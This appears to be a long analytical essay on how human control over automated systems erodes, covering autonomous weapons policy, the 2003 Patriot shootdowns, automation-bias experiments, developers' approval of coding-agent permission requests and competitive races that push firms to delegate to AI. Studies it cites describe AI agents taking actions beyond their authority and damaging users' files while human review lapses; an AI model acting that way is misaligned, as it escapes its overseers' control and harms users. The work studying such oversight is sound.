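At least 30 countries already had automatic defences with a person on the loop when Scharre spoke in 2015. He was fairly relaxed about these because the operators are on the same ship or base as the weapon and can physically disable it if it malfunctions and stops responding to commands. He was more worried about automated forces that meet each other far from their owners, and he compared the danger to the 2010 flash crash.

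Suppose two navies patrol the same strait with uncrewed boats. One navy's boats warn off any vessel within five kilometres by pointing a targeting radar at it. The other navy's boats treat a targeting radar as the start of an attack and shoot. Each rule would look reasonable to the officers who approved it. Each navy may have tested its boats for years, but never against the other's software, which is secret. The first time boats from the two navies meet, they fight a battle that no officer ordered.

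Scharre called the possible result a "flash war" and suggested that countries agree on "rules of the road" for such encounters. Nobody has the power to halt two hostile navies at once, the way an exchange could halt trading for everyone during the flash crash.

For a skirmish between boats to become the war Scharre feared, either leaders must take the exchange of fire for a deliberate attack, or the machines must control enough force to do enormous damage before anyone intervenes. The danger is therefore greatest where automated weapons come close to nuclear ones. Sauer (2016), in *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, warned that swarms of small, stealthy drones might seem to threaten a country's nuclear forces and make the country quicker to use them. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke also concentrated on swarms and nuclear weapons when they examined whether military AI could contribute to a global catastrophe.

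Sauer also pointed out that commanders have a selfish reason to keep people involved, because an autonomous weapon that goes wrong may kill their own soldiers faster than anyone can stop it. They had good reason to worry about this after Patriot missile crews shot down allied aircraft in 2003.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 on 21 November 2012, two days after Human Rights Watch published its report. It was the first public policy of any country on autonomous weapons. The directive defines them as weapons that, after someone has switched them on, choose and attack targets "without further intervention by a human operator". A weapon counts as autonomous under this definition even if someone is watching and could override it. The rules depend on the type of weapon:

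| Type of weapon | Rule in 2012 |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous: attacks only targets that an operator has selected | No special senior approval |
| Supervised: defends a crewed vehicle or a base against sudden or massed attack, and never selects people as targets | No special senior approval |
| Autonomous, but uses only non-lethal, non-physical force such as jamming, and only against equipment | No special senior approval |
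| Any other autonomous weapon | Two under secretaries of defence and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it, before development and again before use |

The 2012 US directive on autonomy in weapons systems required all the weapons it covered to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but did not define "appropriate". In its *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, Human Rights Watch asked whether one operator in charge of a dozen weapons would be enough. The deputy secretary of defence could waive many of the requirements in cases of urgent military need, though a legal review would still be required. The CIA, which was conducting its own drone strikes, did not have to follow the directive.

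Human Rights Watch nevertheless considered the policy a moratorium in effect, with some exceptions. The physicist Mark Gubrud disagreed. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Gubrud (2015) noted that the Pentagon itself denied having a moratorium, since officials could approve a lethal autonomous weapon whenever they thought it met the criteria. He considered the category of semi-autonomous weapons an even bigger gap. His example was the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, which can steer around unexpected threats, search for an enemy fleet and pick out one ship to attack, all without contact with a person. The Pentagon classified it as semi-autonomous, which implies that an operator can "select" a ship the missile has not yet found.

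Gubrud was surely right that this boundary will not prevent much. If a weapon can do everything itself but waits for a person to say "go", its owner can remove the wait with a small software change. Sauer concluded that an arms control inspector could therefore hardly tell whether a particular weapon was operating autonomously at a particular moment.

The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023. The new version kept the senior review and the phrase about appropriate human judgement, set up a working group to advise on reviews, and required weapons that use AI to follow the department's ethical principles for AI. It also extended the exemption for supervised defences to weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels. This is a bigger change than it sounds, because Scharre's reassurance about the older defences depended partly on people being close enough to shut them down by hand,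 and nobody is aboard an uncrewed boat. Since the end of 2024, a law has required annual reports to Congress on the lethal autonomous weapons that the department approves and deploys.

Critics still ask for a stricter standard. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) argued for "meaningful human control", a phrase the campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013. This standard is meant to exclude an operator who presses a button without thinking, whereas under the directive officials might decide that no human judgement was appropriate.

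The policy is also only self-imposed, and Human Rights Watch expected it to weaken if other countries deployed autonomous weapons first. Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defence, came close to confirming this in March 2016, in remarks that Sauer reproduced. He promised that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to machines except where events move faster than people can react. But he added that the country might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are" and would then have to decide how to compete.

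### Lawful weapons and failed forecasts

Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, both at the US Naval War College, wrote the best-known legal reply to Human Rights Watch. They accepted that the law already prohibits some conceivable autonomous weapons, but argued that the legality of most depends on how and where a commander uses them. A weapon that can't tell a soldier from a farmer would be unlawful in a village but might be lawful against submarines in mid-ocean. They also thought a ban might rule out weapons that would spare civilians better than existing ones.

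This is a reasonable answer to the claim that such weapons are unlawful by nature, but it hardly addresses the claim that people will give up control, which Schmitt and Thurnher predicted themselves. They expected staffing costs, jamming and speed to "drive the United States to discard its practice" of keeping a person in the loop. In another legal reply, *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers*, Anderson and Waxman (2012) likewise held that lethal autonomous machines would inevitably reach the battlefield, though in small steps.

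Opponents and defenders of the weapons made much the same forecast, and neither group was trying to prove anything about superintelligent AI. That makes the forecast more credible, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had not read one another. Schmitt and Thurnher, for instance, quoted Adams to support their point about tempo.

Andrew Herr doubted the forecast itself, citing the history of dogfighting. In the 1960s American planners believed that radar and guided missiles had made dogfighting obsolete. The armed forces largely stopped teaching it and bought a fighter, the F-4, without an internal gun. Over Vietnam they lost one aircraft for every two they shot down. The Air Force responded by upgrading its missiles and aircraft, but its ratio of kills to losses did not improve. The Navy founded the school known as TOPGUN to improve its pilots' skills, and from 1970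 to 1973 it shot down more than 12 aircraft for each one it lost.

The planners were wrong mainly about the timing. By the Gulf War of 1991, American pilots won nearly all their air-to-air victories with missiles, although a person still decided when to fire. Some of Herr's other evidence has not held up well. He relied on the success of human-computer chess teams, which according to Gwern Branwen had already begun to lose their advantage, and on computers' inability to spot a traffic light from a moving car.

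His point about hacking has held up better. In a war game he described, the players defended a chain of islands by using cyberweapons to disable an approaching fleet's engines and defences. If such attacks work, a force without people aboard is especially vulnerable, because nobody is there to notice that the instruments are wrong. A country therefore has more reason to keep some people near its weapons as its enemies get better at hacking.

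### Decisions that allow more time

Schmitt and Thurnher used the "OODA loop" to extend the speed argument from single shots to war in general. The letters stand for observe, orient, decide and act, and the side that completes this cycle faster keeps its enemy off balance. Schmitt and Thurnher concluded that a force without fully autonomous weapons would inevitably lose the initiative.

That follows only if the human decision takes up a large part of the cycle. A drone that flies for 30 minutes to reach its target and then waits one minute for approval would finish only about 3% sooner without the wait. An invasion plan takes weeks, so a general who spends an hour on it barely delays it. Eric Drexler made a similar exception for strategic decisions, even though he accepted that missile defence might require machines to have control. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* quotes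 Marine Corps doctrine, which holds that a military decision "is not merely a mathematical computation" and demands experience and creativity. It is hard to use much of either in ten seconds, but easier in an hour.

The pressure can still reach slower decisions if machines speed up everything around them. Suppose analysts used to find one target a day and an officer took a minute to approve it. If software then proposes a target every ten seconds, 360 arrive in an hour and the officer can review 60. More officers wouldn't help a ship under missile attack, because they can't delay the missile, but here six officers could review every target. However, the commander could instead ask the one officer to spend ten seconds on each target, which requires no extra staff.

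In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that during the war in Gaza, officers often spent about 20 seconds reviewing each person whom a program called Lavender had marked as a suspected militant. The Israeli military denied relying on the program in this way and said analysts checked every target. If the report is accurate, the officers hurried because the army wanted to get through a long list, not because an incoming missile forced them to.

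War Room (2026), the online journal of the US Army War College, published a similar warning about future command systems. It predicted that officers who had become bottlenecks would bundle decisions, defer too much to the AI's recommendations, or change the system's settings without permission. On this view, if a commander insists on human approval at machine speed, officers will give it without much thought.

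Nuclear weapons provide the clearest case in which extra minutes were useful. In September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a handful of missiles. Herr recounts how the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more missiles, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launch. He correctly reported a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as missiles. Petrov had minutes to compare the alarm with other information, whereas a Phalanx operator has only seconds.

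The Soviet Union later automated part of its nuclear retaliation. Common Dreams' *Robot Generals* (2020) describes Perimeter, a semi-automatic system meant to launch missiles if sensors detected nuclear explosions and all communications from Moscow had stopped. The system may have reduced the pressure on Soviet leaders to act quickly. Valery Yarynich, an officer who worked on it, later explained that leaders who trusted it to retaliate after their deaths could wait to see whether an alarm was genuine. However, the system itself might have made a catastrophic mistake.

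Governments have so far been unwilling to let AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control that decision. The agreement isn't binding, but it suggests that leaders don't apply the speed argument to every decision, even when they have only minutes to decide.

### Ukraine and the talks in Geneva

The war in Ukraine has been the largest test of the incentives Sparrow described, and the communication link has mattered more than speed. Both sides jam radio signals so heavily that a pilot often loses a small attack drone in the last few hundred metres. Engineers therefore added software that locks on to the target while the pilot can still see it and then steers the drone by itself. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share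 of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. Few commanders would refuse that improvement, because an army needs almost seven drones for each hit at 15% and fewer than one and a half at 75%.

The person still picks the target here, so the Pentagon would call the drone semi-autonomous. Both armies have also flown drones that unreel a fibre-optic cable many kilometres long. The cable cannot be jammed, so the pilot can keep control throughout. It is heavy and can snag or break, but thousands of these drones have been used in combat, which shows that removing the person was not the only way to deal with jamming.

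There is weaker evidence that a weapon has found and attacked people without a human choosing the targets. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that forces in Libya had used a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, which could attack without a data link to its operator. The panel did not establish whether the drone had attacked anyone without that link.

These changes fit the argument that people would hand over control gradually and by choice. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* describes how soldiers once aimed every weapon themselves. Laser-guided bombs took over some of the aiming, but a soldier on the ground still had to mark the target. Satellite guidance then shifted more of the work to the weapon. Semafor's *Autonomous weapons need more guardrails as AI takes hold* similarly describes autonomy as a continuum and the debate about a human in the loop as out of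 date.

Diplomatic talks on autonomous weapons have moved more slowly than the engineering. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014. Fourteen countries had called for a ban by 2016. According to CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), the members could not agree on what an autonomous weapon was, though in 2019 they agreed that human responsibility for the use of force "must be retained". In December 2024, 166 countries in the UN General Assembly voted for further talks and three, including Russia, voted against. The treaty's members gave their experts until a review conference in November 2026 to work out the elements of an agreement.

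Frank Kendall, who was US Air Force secretary until January 2025, doubts that a ban on autonomous weapons could work. He supports arms control if it is "meaningful and enforceable" (Kendall 2026, *Frank Kendall on the trouble with banning autonomous weapons*). His book is subtitled *The Future of Warfare Whether We Like It Or Not*. By June 2026 the Air Force had put into production its first Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets designed to fly alongside piloted fighters.

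### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 a dispute over who may limit military AI reached the American courts. Anthropic had sought assurances that the armed forces would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that might endanger national security. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The company requested a rehearing on 13 October, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026).

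In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) explained that the appeals court majority had accepted the government's view that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. But in August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

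The dispute adds a kind of pressure that Adams and Sparrow did not discuss. They imagined an army giving up control because its enemy was faster. Here the government punished a supplier, Anthropic, for asking to keep a limit on its product. The government's concern was understandable, since commanders do not want a contractor to be able to veto an operation halfway through. But the same reasoning would count against any developer that kept the ability to stop its AI from doing something dangerous, and rival developers can see what happened to Anthropic.

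The case doesn't show that the Pentagon was about to put Claude in charge of weapons. A language model that takes seconds or minutes to answer would be too slow for a Phalanx, and Directive 3000.09 would require senior approval for most other lethal uses without a human operator. Anthropic went to court over its limit on autonomous weapons, but expected that it might eventually give the limit up. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that current models were not reliable enough to run them.

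## Patriot missile crews and the weakening of human approval

The Pentagon's directive calls for human judgement over the use of force, and an operator's approval is the usual sign that somebody has exercised it. In the spring of 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. People were at the controls both times. Several inquiries examined what the operators had seen, what they could have checked and why the missiles were launched.

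### The Tornado, 23 March 2003

The Patriot batteries in Kuwait were there to stop ballistic missiles. Their crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

At 2:48 a.m. local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew saw a symbol on their display for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired. Both men in the Tornado died instantly.

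The British board of inquiry accepted that the crew had followed their rules of engagement but found their checks were poor. The Tornado's answering equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio, and the crew lacked wider information about which aircraft were flying where.

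The crew's query was also a less independent check than it seemed. The Patriot computer had already used the missing reply as one of its grounds for classifying the Tornado as a missile, so getting no answer gave the crew little new evidence. The computer's other criteria were very broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of just the ones Iraq was known to have.

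Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and had not focused on teaching them to recognise false alarms. US Central Command found no negligence and disciplined nobody, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

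### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must approve each launch, and an automatic mode, in which the operator supervises and can intervene. Crews needed the automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so commanders left it on but had the launchers put on standby. Nothing could then fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready".

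John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. According to his *Patriot Wars* (2017), radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, which he either didn't know or had forgotten, and the first available launcher fired. The missile searched for a target with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

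Central Command's summary gives a different account. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for a missile. As each reported a missile, the others became "increasingly confident", and the centre ordered two launches. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers broke standard launch procedures, though the public summary didn't explain how.

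The two accounts differ on whether anyone meant to fire. In Hawley's account, the improvised approval step failed because the officer didn't realise he was giving approval. In Central Command's, people decided to fire and treated agreement between the batteries as confirmation. If the same interference misled both radars, the second battery's report added very little evidence.

### What investigators said about trust

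The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles. It also found that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach would suit defense against a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days of war, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

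Those numbers make blind trust dangerous even if the software is very good. If each sortie counts as one chance to make a mistake, two mistakes in 41,000 sorties mean that the system handled more than 99.99% of friendly flights correctly. But it engaged only nine real missiles, so two of its 11 engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. An operator who hears that the system is almost never wrong about aircraft may not realise how often it could be wrong when it recommends firing.

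Hawley's earlier report for the Army, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), quoted from the classified inquiries. They mentioned "blind faith in technology" and training based on "rote drills", and the Army's board called Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard. Operational tests had already shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training did not cover this. The Army had become complacent because of Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, and had then reduced its crews' training and experience.

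Hawley had warned about this in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he has some stake in being proved right. But the British board and the Defense Science Board, which had no such stake, also pointed to the training. It is less clear how much trust mattered. The Defense Science Board thought the data were often too thin to establish exact causes, and it listed the poor performance of the identification equipment as the first failing, so a sceptical crew might also have fired at an aircraft that sent no identification signal.

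### Why approval becomes a formality

Long before 2003, writers on automation expected human checks to weaken, for several reasons. The simplest is that people have too little time to check, which can happen as easily with a long list of cases as with an incoming missile.

Suppose an official reviews a program's recommendations on benefit claims and receives 500 in an eight-hour shift. That leaves less than a minute for each, even without breaks. If a proper check takes five minutes, the official can check only 96 of them. If one recommendation in a thousand is wrong, an official who approves everything without reading it will be right 99.9% of the time. An error will arrive about every second day and look much like the correct recommendations.

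In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that engineers often automate a decision because a computer can weigh more information, faster, than a person can. A person supervising such a computer can't repeat its work as it happens, and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable.

Bainbridge's better-known argument was about lost skill. Operators who rarely take control get out of practice, but they have to take over when something unusual happens, which demands more skill than routine work. She concluded that the most reliable automatic systems may need the most investment in operator training. Organisations tend to do the opposite, because a system that runs itself seems to need less expertise. Hawley thought that an automated system with a poorly trained crew was in practice fully automated.

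People also come to trust a system with a good record. In 1992 Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn discussed a program that advised hospital staff on whether to continue intensive care. They feared that staff would get used to acting on its recommendations and find its authority increasingly hard to challenge. Sotala cited their argument and added a military example from Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who described robots that detect snipers and point them out to soldiers. If the soldiers have learned to trust the alerts, one could say that they are already carrying out the robot's orders, and that their approval is a formality that arming the robot would remove.

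That goes a little too far, because pulling the trigger becomes a formality only once soldiers stop looking before they shoot. Having to pull it gives a soldier a reason to look, and a soldier who looks may see that the "sniper" is a photographer with a long lens.

Blame gives people another reason to agree with the machine. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky observed that officials often follow procedure to the letter so that nobody can hold them responsible for a mistake. Sotala thought that following an AI's recommendations would protect them even better. The benefits official shows why. Suppose this official catches 80% of the program's errors but also objects, wrongly, to 1% of its sound recommendations:

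| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Errors reaching the official | Share of objections that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Five a day | 45% |
| 1 in 1,000 | One every two days | 7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | One every 20 days | 0.8% |

As the program improves, the official's objections become less credible, even though the official is as careful as before. A manager who looks only at how often the objections are right will conclude that the official wastes everyone's time.

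Blame can also push people to overrule a machine. Hawley reports that the Army's board recommended a reprimand for the officer in the F/A-18 case for not aborting the missile in flight, though Central Command later said that no disciplinary action was warranted. If an organisation punished people only for failing to overrule a machine, they would overrule it often. But accidents are rare and complaints about delay are common, so in ordinary weeks the pressure is mostly to approve.

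### Experiments on automation bias

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experimental evidence in 2010. They distinguished complacency, in which people monitor a machine too little, from automation bias, which affects their decisions. People make errors of omission when they miss a problem because the machine gave no alert, and errors of commission when they follow its wrong recommendation. The review found both complacency and bias in experts as well as beginners. Complacency appeared mainly when other tasks competed for people's attention, and practice alone didn't eliminate it.

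Parasuraman had run one of the classic experiments with Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh in 1993. Volunteers kept a simulated aircraft on course and managed its fuel by hand while an automatic system watched the engine gauges. The volunteers were supposed to catch any faults the system missed. They caught about 33% of these when the system's reliability stayed constant and about 82% when it kept changing. People who only had to monitor the gauges caught nearly all of them. This suggests that the volunteers could see the faults but had stopped looking once the system seemed predictable.

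Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested both kinds of error in 1999, with students in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, and others had only the instruments. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the instruments contradicted it and they knew the instruments were accurate.

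Most of these volunteers were students with little at stake, and the machines failed far more often than a real cockpit system would. It is hard to say which way this biases the results, because professionals have more to lose but also spend years watching equipment that rarely fails. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that interfaces contribute to automation bias even in users as highly trained as pilots.

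### Training, accountability and planted errors

There is reasonable evidence that organisations can keep their reviewers alert if they try, though most of it shows that these efforts reduce the problem without eliminating it.

In 2008 Manzey and two colleagues, Elin Bahner and Anke-Dorothea Hüper, had 24 people run a simulated life-support system with the help of a program that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the program make mistakes during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly. The training reduced complacency but did not eliminate it.

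Whether accountability helps depends on what people have to answer for. In a study published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors of both kinds when told they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Students who had to answer for something else, such as their speed, did not improve. An employer who measures reviewers by the number of cases they finish should therefore expect little benefit from making them accountable. Telling airline pilots that they were accountable made no clear difference, but pilots who already felt responsible for how they used the automation double-checked it more.

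Planting test errors helps make up for the rarity of real ones. Airports do this with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched images of cluttered bags for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the bags contained one, but 30% when only one bag in a hundred did. In a later study, short sessions with many targets and immediate feedback improved people's searches when targets became rare again. For the benefits official, ten planted errors a day would raise the error rate from one in a thousand to about one in fifty. They would also show the manager what the official does when the program is wrong.

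People can also supervise AI agents well under good conditions. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants used websites with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms and misleading defaults. In 14 of 16 tasks, they were less likely to fall for these designs when they supervised an agent, often because they stopped it as soon as it did something unexpected. But eight participants described switching their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, and they often missed what it did.

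The Patriot programme tried several of these remedies. The Defense Science Board wanted training exercises with "unbriefed surprises". The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* lists better radio links and software that identifies aircraft more accurately. By 2017, according to Hawley, instructors also taught crews to question the system's classifications and used incidents like those of 2003 in training. But training was not much longer than before, crew members still moved to other jobs before they were proficient, and similar mistakes occurred in tests that departed from the script.

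Hawley accepted that some organisations, such as air traffic control centres and nuclear submarines, do stay wary for years. They do this by building a separate culture, often against the habits of the larger organisation. Good preparation is also easy to lose. In *Five minutes of chaos*, Seck described how the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet in December 2024, after what investigators called a pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

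A Patriot crew can also become too sceptical. Hawley thought people who supervised the system too closely could be overwhelmed in a large missile attack. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. The restriction did no harm because no further Iraqi ballistic missiles came, but Hawley thought it had effectively taken Patriot out of the war.

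### How people approve the actions of coding agents

Software developers who use coding agents, AIs that write and change programs, now face a milder version of the Patriot crew's task many times a day. The agent asks them for permission to run commands, open files or use the internet. The best recent data on human approval comes from users of these agents.

Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. That figure alone proves little, because most requests are harmless. Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so they were evidently willing to disagree with it when a question seemed worth their attention.

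Anthropic also tested how people respond to dangerous approval requests. A research firm hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring, and changed one request in each session into a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers may have been careless because they were working in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was replacing these requests with an automatic check.

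A smaller experiment gave a less bleak result. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who had to rule on each action in a simulated day approved 40% of those that went beyond the agent's authority (96 of 238). Each person ruled on only 18 actions, seven of which were overreaching. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but people may have done better here because problems were common, as in Wolfe's luggage experiment.

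Developers know they often don't read permission requests closely. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 practitioners how they handle these requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 21% approved by default, and 34% had become less careful over time. "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests," one interviewee said.

Being careful in general doesn't seem to stop people from approving agents' actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action this way, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. The figure was 70% among developers who had heard of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents and 43% among those who had not,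 and the gap remained after adjusting for how much they used agents. Developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were more careful about several of the riskiest actions. Knowing about the danger in general seems to help less than having something specific to examine, though a survey can't establish causation.

The harm from this is harder to measure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. Weak human review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request didn't make clear what the action would do. The collection doesn't show how often agents damage files, because it leaves out sessions in which nothing went wrong.

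Users also approve more actions without review as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that, in Anthropic's usage data, new users let the agent run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) points out that some of the increase may come from people changing a default setting they never liked. People who dislike working with agents also probably give up long before their 750th session, which could explain part of the increase.

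Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening. That may be a better use of a developer's attention. Armed forces had planned the same move for their weapons, from having a person "in the loop" to having one "on the loop". This kind of supervision works for mistakes that a person notices in time and can undo.

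Anthropic responded to the weakness of human approval by asking people for it less often. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on most of its individual and team plans used the automatic check by default, though the company still advised people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

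## The company run by an AI, and competition between firms

Kaj Sotala expected firms to put AI systems in charge of departments and eventually of the whole business. He argued this in two blog posts in 2016 and developed the argument in his later book chapter.

### Why a firm would put an AI in charge

A firm replaces a worker with a machine when the machine costs less than the salary, and the machine may also work faster, for longer and with fewer errors. Sotala thought general AI would speed up this replacement. Narrow software often needs major changes before it can do a new task, so some jobs aren't worth automating. An AI that could learn many kinds of work would remove much of that expense. As firms automate their routine work, the jobs left over are the ones that need flexibility, which makes a flexible AI more valuable.

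Sotala suggested that an AI could run a business better than human managers because it would think faster, handle more information at once and work for a single purpose, without the office politics of a large organisation. A firm whose competitors had such an AI would want one that was smarter and freer to act.

In his chapter he described two ways for an AI's control to grow. A firm can widen the powers of a system it already has or install a more capable one. In practice the two happen together. Suppose a wholesaler's software forecasts demand, and a buyer checks the forecast before placing orders. The next version can also negotiate with suppliers, so the wholesaler no longer needs the buyer and loses the person who knew what a sensible order looked like.

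Sotala warned that without enough regulation this could become a "race to the bottom of human control", in which firms or states give their AI systems more autonomy to get ahead of one another. He compared it to governments that keep cutting taxes to attract businesses. Each cut gives the other governments a reason to cut their own taxes, even though no single cut looks reckless.

Sotala's argument is weakest in its reliance on history. Looms and calculators took over work, but their owners never used them to decide which markets to enter. His forecast depends on an AI that makes such decisions better than people do, and he mostly assumed that one would arrive.

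### Two firms that would both rather not

Competition could push firms into an outcome none of them wants. Suppose two firms each make £10 million a year in profit. If only one lets an AI make its decisions, it reacts faster and takes £5 million of profit from the other, but the AI's mistakes cost it £3 million a year on average. If both delegate, neither is faster, and the mistakes reduce each firm's profit to an average of £7 million a year.

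| Profit in £ million (firm A, firm B) | B keeps human control | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps human control | 10, 10 | 5, 12 |
| A delegates | 12, 5 | 7, 7 |

If firm B keeps human control, firm A can raise its profit from 10 to 12 by delegating. If B delegates, A can raise its profit from 5 to 7 by doing the same. So A delegates regardless of what B does, and B reasons the same way. Each ends up with 7, although both would prefer the 10 they earned when both kept human control.

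Delegating is profitable here because the £5 million taken from the rival exceeds the £3 million lost to mistakes. Courts could make firms pay for harm that currently falls on their customers, which might push the cost of mistakes above £5 million. A fine of more than £2 million for delegating would also remove the incentive, as would customers' preference for dealing with people if it cut the gain below £3 million.

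The two firms could also agree to keep human control. A firm that broke the agreement would gain £2 million in the first year, but once its rival did the same, it would earn £3 million a year less than before. That should deter any reasonably patient firm, provided each can tell whether the other's managers still make the decisions or only approve the AI's. However, a third firm could enter the market without signing the agreement.

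The dilemma also disappears if delegation saves each firm £4 million in wages. Each firm then earns £11 million when both delegate, so neither has a reason to want an agreement. If the AI's mistakes also hurt people outside the two firms, the table leaves out that harm, and a government that listened only to the firms would hear no complaints.

Sotala expected startups to delegate first, since established companies have more to lose from a malfunction. The example supports him. An average loss of £3 million might mean a one-in-ten chance each year of losing £30 million. A startup with £1 million can lose no more than that, so its average loss is £100,000, and the rest of the damage falls on its creditors and victims. In his chapter, Sotala imagined someone giving several AIs a little money and a company each to run. The founder would risk only that money, and any company that did well would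 put pressure on older firms to copy it.

### The race model of 2013

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a harsher competition, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI and only the winner's AI matters. Sotala pointed to it as a simplified version of his own race to the bottom. The model has five quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
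- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ.
- μ therefore measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
- *e* is enmity, from 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins to 1 if a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow a team down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0.

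Suppose two teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 1 both start at a safety level of 0.9, and neither knows how capable either team is. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning is worth 0.9 to it, so it gains 0.009. It also loses 0.005, because it would have won half the time anyway and those wins are now slightly more dangerous. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team benefits from the cut. Both teams keep cutting until the gain and loss are equal, at a safety level of 0.5, where the chance of disaster is 50%.

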